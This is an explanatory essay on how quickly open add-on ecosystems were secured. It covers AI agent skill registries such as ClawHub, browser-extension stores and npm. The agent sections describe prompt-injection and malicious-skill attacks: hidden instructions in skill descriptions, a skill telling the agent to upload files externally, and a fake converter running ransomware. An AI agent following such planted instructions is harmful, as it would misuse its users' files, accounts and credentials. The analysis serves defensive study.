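# How Quickly Open AI Agent Ecosystems Become Secure After Going Viral

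## What it means for an open software ecosystem to become secure

An open software ecosystem consists of a program, the add-ons that outsiders write for it, and the catalogues that distribute the add-ons. Web browsers have extensions, phones have apps, and JavaScript programmers use packages from a catalogue called npm. Since late 2025, AI agents have had a similar ecosystem, in which a stranger's add-on can use a person's files, accounts and passwords. Several of the older ecosystems became popular first and were hardened later, usually after somebody had abused them. Hardening means that an ecosystem's operators add and enforce controls that make abuse rarer or less damaging. How long did each control take to arrive in the older ecosystems, and should we expect agents to follow the same course?

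### Agents, skills and registries

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent framework is software that acts on that text. It passes the model's output to a command line, a browser or a mail account, returns the result to the model, and repeats until the task is done. One such framework, OpenClaw, had more than 141,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub by the time of *ClawdPwned*, a study of its add-ons. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the assistant can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use network services and, if its owner connects a chat account, message anyone.

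A skill is an add-on for an agent, packaged as a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The author may add scripts, but writing a skill requires no programming. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December, and that several dozen agent products have since adopted it. The paper's sample skill handles PDF files. Its description states when the skill is relevant, and its body instructs the agent to run a bundled script that extracts the text. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface, such as a web search, and a skill as a reusable procedure that may call many tools.

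The agent loads a skill in stages. At startup, the framework puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any request. A hostile sentence in a description therefore takes effect from installation onward, even if the user never needs the skill. When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md file. If the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it, and only the output enters the model's context, not the code.

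Most users find skills in a registry. *Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024) defines a package registry as the service that stores and indexes packages and lets people and programs download them. ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw. SkillsMP, which serves many agents, indexes more than four million skill files, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

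### What a user grants by installing a skill

Installing a skill means copying its folder to where the agent looks for skills. From then on, its instructions work inside the agent's existing session, with whatever shell, files, network access and credentials the agent already has. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the skill gains no new privileges but can direct an agent that already has them. Security engineers call such always-available access ambient authority, and a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority a confused deputy. Yang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a skill that summarises spreadsheets and then tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation", an attack that requires no password or malicious code.

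Li and colleagues describe the problem as a consent gap. The user approves roughly the actions that a skill declares, but installing the skill grants it everything the agent is able to do. The grant covers all later sessions without further prompts. It also attaches to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version, so it still applies if the author later rewrites the instructions. In December 2025, researchers at the security group Cato CTRL demonstrated the consequence with a skill advertised as a GIF converter, which downloaded and ran real ransomware while returning normal-looking output to the agent.

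Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 listings from SkillsMP and ClawHub in July and August 2026 to estimate how much authority skills can exercise. Half contained evidence that the skill could run shell commands, 35% that it could read files, 31% that it could send data over the network, and 13% that it could reach credentials. A language model inferred these capabilities from the contents of each skill's folder. The sample comes from the middle of the popularity range, so the figures are not rates for either registry as a whole. The capabilities also do not indicate bad intent, since only about one listing in twenty received a threat verdict.

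The format has a field where authors can list tools, but it only pre-approves those tools and restricts nothing. Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, only 770 declared anything, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. Developers of Android apps and browser extensions did the opposite, requesting more permissions than they used. Pandey and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to enforcement. Android and the browsers prevented apps from using permissions their developers had not requested, while a skill loses nothing if its author leaves the field empty.

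### Two kinds of attack

Publishing a harmful skill is a software supply-chain attack. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022) defines such attacks as injecting malicious code into software components to compromise downstream users. The victim installs or updates something that looks trustworthy. An attacker may register a name one letter away from a popular one, or take over a respected author's account and deliver the malicious code as a routine update. The definition has to be broadened slightly for skills, because the malicious component can be a paragraph of English.

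In a prompt injection attack, an agent follows instructions hidden in text it was given as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate whose CV contains a hidden line that gets the model to approve it for interview. SQL injection, an older attack on databases, exploited a similar confusion, but engineers could fix it by having queries carry instructions and data separately. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

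Skills are harder to review because they consist entirely of instructions. A reviewer has to judge whether each command serves the skill's stated purpose, and cannot just look for commands where only data should be. Even a skill with no malicious instructions may send the agent to a web page that an attacker has written. OpenClaw warns users that an agent that takes messages only from its owner is still exposed through the pages, emails and attachments it reads.

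### The add-ons and the host

Vetting skills therefore cannot secure an agent on its own, however well a registry does it. Developers can also harden the host, which is the agent framework on the user's machine together with its default settings. They decide whether the host accepts connections from the internet, whether it asks before running a command, and whether it confines commands to a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the rest of the machine.

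OpenClaw's defaults are mixed. A later version of OpenClaw's *Security* states that a regular installation listens only to its own machine, and that most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of acting on the message. The earlier version, however, states that by default the agent runs commands on the host without an approval prompt and that the sandbox is opt-in. A diagram in OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* contradicts this by labeling the sandbox as the default. The threat model's text, however, rates the remaining risk from malicious skills as high, despite several layers of scanning at ClawHub, because skills run with the agent's privileges and without their own sandbox.

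A registry's vetting and the protections in place where its skills run can change independently. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code, the company's coding agent, unless the user switches on its isolation modes. This difference required no change to any registry. A history of agent security therefore needs to date the two kinds of hardening separately, or a safer network default will be mistaken for progress in vetting.

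### Eight levels of control

Cable and Steindler's scale for package registries has four levels of maturity, from very little security at level 0 to practices such as compulsory multi-factor login for all maintainers at level 3. It suits registries well, but it doesn't cover hosts that reject unapproved code, or laws. The scale below extends further, and today's skill registries include examples of its lower steps. ClawHub, for instance, is open to publishing and relies partly on user reports, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*.

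| Level | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Open publishing | SkillsMP lists skills and, according to Yang and colleagues, runs no scanner |
| 1 | Removal after reports | A ClawHub user reports a skill, and moderators can hide it |
| 2 | Automated scanning after publication | A registry scans skills that users can already install and attaches warnings |
| 3 | Scanning that must finish before installation | A registry withholds a new version until the scanner clears it |
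| 4 | Publisher verification | A registry requires every author to log in with a second factor |
| 5 | Human review | People as well as software checked each ChatGPT plugin before the store published it |
| 6 | A host that refuses unapproved code | A browser will not load an extension that lacks an approved signature |
| 7 | A legal duty | A statute forbids the sale of cameras that share one factory password |

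Level 3 introduces mandatory vetting, a check that an add-on must pass before ordinary users can install it. Level 4 requires verifying the author's identity. ClawHub requires a GitHub account at least 14 days old, which slows the use of throwaway accounts but identifies nobody. Li and colleagues found no skill marketplace that ties publication to a verified identity. Level 6 is the first to prevent users from bypassing the registry by copying a folder from a website.

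The levels are ordered by strictness, but ecosystems do not move through them in sequence. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plugins in 2023 with mandatory review, so its store opened at level 5, the strictest. Few developers or users adopted it, and OpenAI closed it in April 2024. The next generation of add-ons dropped mandatory review. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, appeared in November 2024 without it, and the major community marketplaces for skills do not require it either.

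Reaching a higher level does not prove that harm has fallen. After malicious campaigns came to light in February 2026, ClawHub added two scanners that could block downloads. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, still found five unblocked malicious skills there in its analysis of February to May. Yang and colleagues tested the scanners with public source code on seven labelled datasets, five of them synthetic. The best one in use at any registry missed 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. At those rates, in a registry of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, the scanner would miss about 5 malicious skills and flag about 1,760 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twenty would be right. Blocking every flagged skill would remove more than a sixth of the catalogue, but displaying warnings instead would teach users to ignore them.

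Some attacks leave nothing for a check to find. For example, a skill can tell the agent to fetch a script from a web address, and the attacker can replace the script after the review. Incident counts can also mislead, because operators tend to tighten rules after abuse and better scanning uncovers more of it. A registry with strict rules may well have more recorded incidents than one with looser rules.

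### What counts as a delay

A delay is the time from a stated starting event to the date a stated control takes effect. Three starting events are common. Opening is the first day outsiders can publish. Viral adoption is the day use passes a stated threshold. The threshold has to name its measure, because stars, downloads and active users can reach the same level years apart. First large abuse is the day someone documents an attack campaign above a stated size, which is usually after the attackers began.

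A hypothetical registry opens on 1 January 2020 but attracts little notice until 1 January 2023, when it passes a million installations. On 1 October 2023 a researcher exposes several hundred malicious add-ons, and from 1 January 2024 the registry holds back every add-on until a scan has finished. Its delay in reaching level 3 is 48 months from opening, 12 months from viral adoption and 3 months from the first large abuse. The longest figure measures how long add-ons could be published before a scan had finished, while the shortest mainly reflects how fast the operators reacted after the abuse became public. All three figures are correct, so a critic and a defender of the registry could cite accurate delays that differ by a factor of sixteen.

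SQL injection is a real example of the same effect. According to David C, researchers first described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults have since made it rare. The time it took to become rare is at least a decade longer when measured from the first description than from the peak.

The end of the interval can also mislead, because operators often announce a rule, apply it to new add-ons some months later, and extend it to old ones later still. If an ecosystem still lacks a control, the delay is not over, and leaving such cases out makes the average delay look shorter than it is. Skills were only fourteen months old in December 2026, so if a control took four years to reach browser extensions, its absence from skill registries is not yet evidence that agent ecosystems are slower.

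The delays in older ecosystems may not be a fair guide to agents. Li and colleagues liken today's skill marketplaces to the early years of npm and its Python equivalent, PyPI, except that a compromised skill acts in the user's own environment rather than inside a single application. The greater damage might push operators to act sooner. But scanners and reviewers must now judge the intent of plain prose, so the same controls may achieve less even if they arrive faster.

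## Browser extensions: from free installation to signed and reviewed code

A browser extension is a small program that runs inside the browser. Many extensions can read and change every page their user opens, including webmail and online banking, which makes them the closest precedent for agent skills. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Google, which makes Chrome, announced most of their extension rules in dated blog posts, so we can trace each control from announcement to enforcement. Mozilla had volunteers reviewing code before Chrome accepted its first extension, while Google's store was almost entirely automated when it opened. Over the next decade, each company moved partway towards the other's approach.

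### Firefox: human review with a way around it

In early 2010 Mozilla ran its catalogue, addons.mozilla.org, on what it called a sandbox model, where "sandbox" meant a waiting area rather than a confined environment for running code. Mozilla's *The Add-on Review Process and You* (2010) describes the steps. Every upload went into the waiting area, labelled "experimental", where only a minority of users could find and install it. Software scanned it for malware and common coding faults. If the author then nominated it for public listing, a reviewer read the code, tried the add-on, and approved it, rejected it or asked for more information. Updates to public add-ons went through a similar queue before reaching users.

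Review was slow and depended on very few people. Mozilla had 74 registered reviewers, most of them volunteers, and only a little over a dozen were active. New add-ons normally waited up to three weeks and updates a couple of days. Even that was an improvement on the previous September, when 305 nominations had been waiting for more than four weeks. Developers complained about the delays, and according to Mozilla's *Removing the Sandbox*, users also wanted add-on updates that had not yet been reviewed.

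The malicious add-ons of 2010 entered Mozilla's catalogue through its waiting area. In January Mozilla removed Master Filer, which installed a Trojan on Windows machines and which the catalogue's single virus scanner had missed. Mozilla's *Please read* (2010) reported that adding two more scanners and rescanning everything had turned up one further infection, in a popular video downloader. Five days later Mozilla's *Update on the AMO Security Issue* (2010) withdrew that finding as a false positive and put affected downloads at under 700. The extra scanners had therefore found no further malware, and their false positive had done some harm to an honest developer's reputation.

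In a worse case that summer, an add-on called Mozilla Sniffer, a doctored copy of a real developer tool, sent whatever users typed into login forms to an outside server. It was available for 36 days, from 6 June to 12 July, and users downloaded it about 1,800 times, according to Mozilla's *Add-on security vulnerability announcement* (2010). No one had reviewed it, and the scanners missed it because its code did not match a known virus. Mozilla was already planning to require a code review before an add-on could appear in the catalogue.

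### Signing, and why it took eighteen months

A stricter catalogue does little about add-ons that never pass through it. Firefox developers could distribute extensions from their own websites, and other programs' installers could add them to the browser without asking the user. Mozilla could remotely disable bad add-ons by putting them on a blocklist, but by February 2015 this was failing. Mozilla's *Introducing Extension Signing* (2015) explains that extensions that broke its rules by hijacking search settings or injecting advertisements came almost exclusively from outside the catalogue, and that their makers had learned to make them hard to find and block.

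A digital signature is a code that Mozilla computes from an add-on's files with a secret key. Firefox checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if any signed file has changed. A valid signature proves that Mozilla has processed this exact file, but not that the file is harmless. Confidence in its safety depends on what Mozilla checked before signing. Under the 2015 plan, Mozilla signed extensions in the catalogue once they passed review. Developers who preferred to distribute elsewhere uploaded the file privately, and Mozilla's software checked it and returned a signed copy. A human review was available if the automated checks failed.

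Mozilla considered requiring all extensions to be distributed through its own catalogue, as Google had done, but rejected that as an unnecessary constraint. Many users still objected to the signing requirement, because anyone who had written an extension for themselves would now need Mozilla's approval to run it in the ordinary version of Firefox. Mozilla refused to add a setting to turn the requirement off, because a malicious installer could have changed that setting too. Instead, it exempted the test versions of Firefox.

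Mozilla originally planned to warn users about unsigned add-ons in the second quarter of 2015 and block them fully twelve weeks later. According to Mozilla's *Add-ons/Extension Signing*, Firefox 40 to 42 only warned about unsigned add-ons, and Firefox 43 blocked them but let users turn the check off. Mozilla's *Add-on Signing Update* (2016) scheduled a block without an override for Firefox 46, to give developers time to finish the transition. The date slipped to version 47, and the block arrived in version 48 on 2 August 2016, according to Mozilla's *48.0 Firefox Release* (2016). This was almost eighteen months after the announcement and at least ten months later than planned. Firefox had then reached level 6 on the eight-level scale of control, at which the host will not load unapproved code.

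A year later, Mozilla relaxed the review required for a signature. *Extension review wait times are about to get much shorter* (2017) announced that software alone would now approve extensions written for a newer, more limited programming interface. Human reviewers would look at them after publication, starting with those that scored highest for risk. A mistake in review would do less harm with these extensions, because they could do only what the interface offered, while old Firefox add-ons could alter almost anything in the browser. But a limited extension can still steal data or computing time. A reader commenting on the announcement pointed to two automatically approved add-ons that contained cryptocurrency miners. Mozilla's Jorge Villalobos replied that the company had disabled them and had no clear policy on miners yet.

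Firefox therefore moved from human review before listing (level 5) to automated approval (level 3) in the year after it reached level 6. Mozilla has since partly reversed the change. Submissions with "a significantly large number of users" now need human review before approval, according to a Mozilla notice that a developer quoted in *AMO review changes to high impact extensions*, a thread on the Firefox support forum.

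### Chrome: an automated store that became compulsory

Google let developers upload extensions to its extension gallery from 23 November 2009. Zheng (2009), in *Extensions*, described the review process as fully automated for most extensions. People reviewed only those that contained native code, which runs outside the browser's protections, or that accessed files on the user's disk. The gallery also signed every package. It opened to users of Chrome's beta version on 8 December with more than 300 extensions, according to Google's *Extensions beta launched, with over 300 extensions!* (2009). By August 2010 it had more than 6,000, and Google (2010) introduced a one-time developer fee of five dollars to limit fraudulent accounts. Google also added a way for developers to prove that they owned a website.

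As with Firefox, the worst abuse bypassed the gallery. Windows programs could add companion extensions to Chrome, which was supposed to ask the user first. Kay (2013), in *Protecting Windows users from malicious extensions*, wrote that attackers were getting around this prompt and that silently installed extensions had become a leading cause of complaints from Windows users. Google said that from January 2014, Chrome on Windows would accept only extensions hosted in its Web Store. This is a stricter version of signing because Chrome disables any extension the store doesn't list, so Google can withdraw an extension everywhere by delisting it. Kay (2014), in *Protecting Chrome users from malicious extensions*, announced that enforcement began on 27 May 2014, about four months late. This was 54 months after the gallery opened to developers but less than seven months after Google announced the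 rule.

Leichtling (2015), in *Continuing to protect Chrome users from malicious extensions*, reported that requests for help with removing unwanted extensions fell by 75% after the rule took effect. Google had exempted Chrome's developer channel, an early test version, so that programmers could opt out. Malicious software began switching users to that channel and installing the extensions there. Mozilla had feared this kind of abuse when it refused to provide an off switch. In May 2015 Google closed the exemption on Windows and promised to do the same on Mac from July.

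### Limits on hidden code, remote code and permissions

Once every extension had to come from the store, the store's review mattered more. By October 2018, the store held more than 180,000 extensions, and nearly half of Chrome's desktop users actively used at least one. In *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by Default*, Wagner (2018) announced several changes. Extensions asking for powerful permissions would get extra review. Users would be able to restrict an extension to chosen websites or make it wait for a click. From 2019, developers would need a second factor to log in, a protection that npm's operators also adopted later.

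The store also banned obfuscated code, which is deliberately scrambled so that people cannot follow it. New extensions had to comply that day and existing ones within about 90 days. Over 70% of the malicious and rule-breaking extensions that Google blocked contained such code. This figure doesn't show what share of obfuscated extensions were malicious or broke the rules, but a simpler reason for the ban was that reviewers need to be able to read code to approve it.

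Mozilla had solved the same problem differently. Mozilla's *Firefox, Chrome and the Future of Trustworthy Extensions* (2018) explains that Firefox developers could publish obfuscated code if they gave reviewers the original source and instructions for rebuilding the published file from it. The post also criticises Google's permission controls, fairly, for not changing the default. An extension that asked for access to all websites still got it at installation, and only users who looked for the setting benefited.

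The larger gap was remotely hosted code, which let an extension change its behaviour after passing review, much as a skill can by fetching a script from the web. Firefox already prohibited this in 2018, reasoning that review doesn't help if developers can change what an extension loads. Chrome addressed the problem with Manifest V3, a new version of the format in which extensions declare what they contain and need. Google's *Improving security in Manifest V3* requires all of an extension's logic to be inside the package that the store reviews, apart from a few special cases such as debugging tools. Manifest V3 also limited what some extensions can do. Ad blockers, for example, could previously inspect each network request and decide how to handle it, but now they mostly give the browser a list of rules to apply. This exposes less of the user's browsing to the extension, but it also made some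 ad blockers less capable, which is a large part of why developers fought it.

Wagner had promised the new format for 2019. According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, Google disabled the old format for all ordinary users on 24 July 2025 and set 31 August 2026 for deleting the remaining old extensions from the store. Payne (2026) reported the deletion that day in *Manifest V2 is officially dead*. Google therefore took almost seven years from the 2018 announcement to switch off the format that allowed remote code. The ban covered new-format extensions earlier, so the full delay applies only to old-format ones, but those were the extensions people had installed.

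### How much got through

*Hulk* (Kapravelos et al., 2014) gives a sense of what the Chrome store missed. It tested about 48,000 extensions by running them. Many malicious extensions do nothing until the user visits a particular bank or social network, so the researchers built pages that supplied the elements an extension looked for, such as a login box. They also triggered the browser events that extensions listen for and recorded what each extension then did. They classed 130 extensions as malicious, about 0.3%, and another 4,712 as suspicious. One flagged extension had 5.5 million users.

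*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal et al., 2015) draws on more complete data, because Jagpal and colleagues worked at Google and could see everything that developers submitted. Their system, WebEval, combined automated analysis of an extension's code and behaviour with information about its developer, and passed doubtful cases to human experts. Over three years it identified 9,523 malicious extensions, almost 10% of all submissions. Google removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation. Fewer than 100 escaped early detection, and those reached more than 50 million users.

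Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, analyzed archived records of the store from July 2020 to February 2023. They counted extensions that Google had removed as malware or for breaking its policies, and others that researchers had shown to be vulnerable. Together these had almost 350 million users. The malware had stayed listed for 380 days on average and the vulnerable extensions for 1,248 days. Half of the extensions with publicly known vulnerabilities were still in the store, unfixed, two years after disclosure.

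The figures of 25 minutes and 380 days measure different things. The first is a median over everything Google caught, including many crude submissions that hardly anyone installed. The second is an average over extensions that lasted long enough for an outside archive to record them. It counts from listing, so an extension that turned malicious after a harmless year has that year included in its total. Neither figure measures how long users were exposed to working malicious code, which would be the most useful thing to know. Still, the studies consistently show that review stopped most bad extensions quickly and that a small number that got past it did nearly all the harm. The share of malicious listings is therefore a poor guide to risk. Outsiders have also had little evidence for judging the review process itself. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) describes the effectiveness of that process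 at detecting forbidden content as still unexplored.

### The approved extension that changes

The easiest way for an attacker to get past review is to take over an extension that has already passed it. Browsers update extensions automatically, and an update that asks for no new permissions normally installs without a prompt. An attacker who controls a popular extension's developer account can therefore reach all its users at once, with the permissions they granted to the original developer's code.

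Attackers were doing this at scale by 2017, when they phished the developers of popular extensions and pushed malicious updates to tens of millions of users (The Hacker News, 2018). Google responded with the second login factor. In December 2024 attackers got around it at Cyberhaven, a data-security company whose extension had roughly 400,000 users. According to the company, an employee received an email, purportedly from the Web Store, threatening to remove the extension. The link led to Google's real authorisation page, where the employee approved an app called "Privacy Policy Extension". That approval gave the attackers permission to publish without needing the password. The employee had a second factor and Google's Advanced Protection, which Wagner had recommended in 2018 for even stronger account security, but neither produced a prompt.

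The attackers uploaded a modified copy of the extension, and it passed the store's review. For about a day, over Christmas, browsers that updated received code designed to steal Facebook sessions, particularly those of people who managed advertising accounts. Cyberhaven was one of many victims. *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025) cites a BleepingComputer report of 35 hijacked Chrome extensions. The ban on remote code didn't stop the attack, because the malicious logic was inside the package and fetched only a configuration file that specified its targets. Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations* explicitly exempts such data from the ban.

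Account security doesn't protect users when an extension's owner sells it. The Register (2018) noted this when Google announced the second factor, and The Great Suspender, a memory-saving tool with about two million users, became the standard example. Its author sold it in 2020, and Google removed it as malware in early 2021. Some publishers instead wait before making their own extensions malicious. In July 2025 the security company Koi described a group of 18 Chrome and Edge extensions with 2.3 million users. Several had worked legitimately for years before an update made them track their users' browsing. In December Koi described another operation, which it named ShadyPanda, that had reached 4.3 million users over seven years. Some of those extensions had earned the store's marks of approval before they became malicious.

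Reviewing every update as strictly as the first version can delay urgent repairs. Firefox did roughly this in 2010, and one developer complained in a comment under Mozilla's explanation of the process that his add-on had stopped working after Facebook changed its layout, while the repaired version sat in the queue. Security fixes also have to wait for review. When researchers found a serious flaw in CoolPreviews, a Firefox add-on, that same summer, its developer and Mozilla had a corrected version reviewed within a day, and automatic updates soon protected more than three-quarters of users. Automatic updates can thus deliver repairs as well as hijacked versions. Mozilla later gave the most widely used extensions priority for human review, which is probably the best compromise so far because those are the accounts worth stealing or buying. Reviewers must still be able to spot a few changed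 lines in a familiar product. Skills raise the same difficulty because their authors can also rewrite the instructions after approval.

### Whether review reduced harm or moved it

The rule both reduced abuse and made some of it harder to notice, and the evidence for a reduction is strongest for the crudest abuse. Help requests fell 75% within a year of the rule, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance. But the figure counts only people who noticed something wrong, such as a hijacked search page. An extension that quietly copies session cookies generates no help requests. Google published the figure without the underlying numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall was harm prevented and how much was harm that became less visible.

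It is also well documented that attackers moved from silent installation to the developer channel, then to the store itself, and then to the accounts and companies behind extensions that users already trusted. Each step took more work. Buying an extension or phishing its developer, for example, is harder than bundling a toolbar with a free download. The added difficulty probably put some attackers out of business, but those who remained reached more users and gained deeper access with each successful attack.

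Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024), published the same month that Hsu, Tran and Fass's findings drew press attention, said that less than 1% of installs from the Chrome Web Store that year included malware, and conceded that some bad extensions still got through. Even a fraction of a percent of so many installs is a great many people, and the figure can only include malware that Google has found. Mozilla said in 2018 that more manual review means fewer malicious extensions, and that its policy kept all unreviewed code out of the browser. By then, software was approving most new Firefox extensions and people were reading some of them afterwards, so the second claim is true only if an automated check counts as a review.

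## npm: stronger accounts without review of packages

Mozilla and Google checked extensions before most users could install them, and attackers learned to take over the accounts of developers who had already passed review. At npm, the JavaScript registry that GitHub has owned since 2020, stronger account security came before package checks. For sixteen years, anyone could publish a package there and anyone else could install it at once. GitHub concentrated on verifying that whoever released a new version was the package's maintainer. It announced an automated scan before release only in July 2026, and it has never required a person to review every package before release.

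### How one compromise spreads

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) reports that npm required little of publishers. To publish a package, a developer created an account and ran one command in a folder containing a short description file. The first person to publish a package became its maintainer and could add other maintainers. The package didn't have to match any public source code, so the code someone read on a project's GitHub page could differ from the code npm delivered.

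Installing is just as easy. One command downloads a package and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. Developers often accept a range of versions, so a malicious new release can be installed without anyone choosing it. They can freeze the versions with a lock file, but that also keeps out security fixes until someone updates the file. Packages could also contain install scripts, which npm ran with the user's full permissions as soon as the download finished, so a malicious package could do harm even if the victim never used it.

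Zimmermann and colleagues measured how many npm packages a single bad release could affect. They traced direct and indirect dependencies in npm's records up to April 2018, which covered 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers. A package's reach is the set of packages that depend on it, directly or indirectly, and that a malicious version of it could therefore affect. The average package had only 2.8 direct dependencies, up from 1.3 in 2011, but once indirect dependencies were counted, its users implicitly trusted about 80 other packages run by about 40 maintainers.

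To see why 40 maintainers is a lot, suppose each has a 1% chance of losing control of their account in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The 1% is invented, but the same calculation works for any rate.

Reach was also very concentrated. The five most influential packages each reached between 134,774 and 166,086 others. The number of maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 packages had risen from 59 in 2015 to 391, and 20 maintainers together could reach more than half the registry. An attacker therefore needed only a handful of accounts, so defenders could in principle concentrate on protecting those accounts.

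### Two attacks in 2018 and the second login factor

In July 2018 an attacker used a maintainer's stolen credentials to release a malicious version of eslint-scope, a component of a popular code-checking tool. Its install script tried to send files from the victim's computer to a remote server. Also in 2018, an attacker persuaded the maintainer of event-stream, a widely used package, to share publishing rights, then removed the maintainer and became sole owner.

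Neither package was an exceptional target. Zimmermann and colleagues found 1,165 other packages with a reach at least as large as event-stream's. They included packages whose developers used eslint-scope only as a tool when measuring its reach, and still found 347 packages with a greater reach.

Two-factor login makes attacks like the one on eslint-scope harder, because a stolen password is no longer enough to log in. It doesn't help against attacks like the one on event-stream, where the attacker was an authorised maintainer who could have passed the two-factor check.

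npm did not make a second factor compulsory for several years. In October 2021 an attacker hijacked ua-parser-js, a package that identifies visitors' browsers, and used it to distribute a cryptocurrency miner. GitHub later described an unprecedented series of account takeovers among developers who had no second factor. In 2022 npm began to require one, first from maintainers of the most depended-upon packages and then from those of all packages it classed as high-impact.

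It made sense to start with the most influential maintainers. In a simulation, Zimmermann and colleagues found that training and vetting about 140 maintainers, including securing their accounts, would halve the number of unvetted maintainers that an average package relied on, and that vetting about 600 would bring it below five. But the simulation assumes that vetted maintainers can no longer be compromised, and two-factor login doesn't guarantee that. A maintainer can still be tricked into typing a six-digit code into a fake login page. Many projects also publish from automated build systems, which can't answer a login prompt, so npm issued tokens, long strings that authorise software to publish. Some tokens bypassed the second factor, and anyone who copied one could release a new version of the package.

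### Provenance and trusted publishing

In 2023, npm introduced signed provenance, which provides the link between a package and its source code that npm had lacked. When a supported build service builds a package, it also produces a signed statement of the repository, source version and build instructions it used. npm publishes the statement with the package, and anyone can check the signature. An attacker who uploads a doctored package from a laptop can't forge a statement that the project's usual build service made it.

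Provenance, like Mozilla's signature on an extension, doesn't show that the code is safe. If an attacker gets malicious code into the repository, the build service will sign a package that contains it. npm also accepted packages without provenance, so an attacker could leave it out and hope that nobody noticed.

Trusted publishing lets maintainers publish packages from a build system without storing a long-lived token there that could be stolen. The maintainer tells npm which repository and build workflow may publish a package. When the workflow runs, the build service gives it a short-lived credential stating its identity, and npm accepts the upload if that identity matches the maintainer's instructions. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), PyPI, the Python registry, pioneered the method in April 2023, and npm adopted it in July 2025, more than two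 years later.

Attackers can still subvert the workflow. One common mistake let strangers run their code on a project's build system by proposing a change to the project. GitHub changed the default behind this mistake in June 2026. Trusted publishing also depends on the same people keeping the repository's name. *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that attackers could have taken over more than 1,500 packages by claiming repository names that had become available again. npm now cancels a new authorisation if nobody publishes successfully with it within 48 hours (Smith, *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*, 2026).

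No person has to approve a release made through trusted publishing. npm's policy for security tools that resemble malware requires a person with a second factor to approve every release, so it forbids direct release through trusted publishing (npm, 2026).

### The Shai-Hulud worm and the plan that followed

On 14 September 2025 GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, a worm spreading through npm. Attackers put a malicious install script into popular packages. The script searched each victim's machine for secrets, including npm tokens, and the worm used stolen credentials to infect more packages. The attack combined automatic execution and concentrated publishing rights, the two weaknesses that Zimmermann and colleagues had described six years earlier. GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the malware.

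GitHub published its plan eight days later. It would limit developers to three ways of publishing: from their own machines with two-factor login, with tokens that expired after seven days, or through trusted publishing. GitHub would also replace six-digit codes with FIDO, a login standard in which a device responds only to the genuine website, so a fake page can't capture a usable login. GitHub said it had intended to let developers adopt trusted publishing at their own pace, but attackers were not waiting for them to do so.

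The restrictions have taken much longer than eight days to arrive. GitHub has since abolished the long-lived "classic" tokens, according to *NPM registry sets stage for more secure package publishing*. But tokens that bypass the second factor could still publish directly in autumn 2026, and GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) gives January 2027, about sixteen months after the plan, as the target for ending this. The delay is understandable because thousands of projects have release systems built around tokens, and cutting off those tokens overnight would stop honest developers from shipping fixes.

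### Axios and the defaults of 2026

The attack on Axios, a package that programs use to fetch data over the web, showed that trusted publishing leaves a package exposed if other ways to publish remain available. According to the lead maintainer's account, which Openwall (2026) quoted on its security mailing list, the attackers used impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a video meeting to deceive the maintainer. They installed remote-control software on the maintainer's computer, took the npm credentials from it, and published two malicious versions of Axios on 31 March 2026. Datadog Security Labs found that the previous genuine version had come through trusted publishing, while the attackers bypassed the build system and published directly from the hijacked account.

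The change of route was visible, and GitHub says that security researchers use this signal to investigate suspicious releases, but npm still accepted the upload. The bad versions were available for about three hours, according to Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*, which attributes the attack to a North Korean group. About 174,000 packages depended on Axios. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) report in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* that the compromise also affected environments running OpenClaw. Vetting agent skills would not have protected those users, because the malicious code came from ordinary software the agent depended on.

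Since May, npm maintainers have been able to use staged publishing, which holds a new version in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. As GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains, this applies even to versions that arrive through trusted publishing, so an attacker who steals an automated system's credentials can't release anything without this approval. Staging is optional, however, and it protects only maintainers who approve from a device the attacker doesn't control. Since June, npm has also made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to object.

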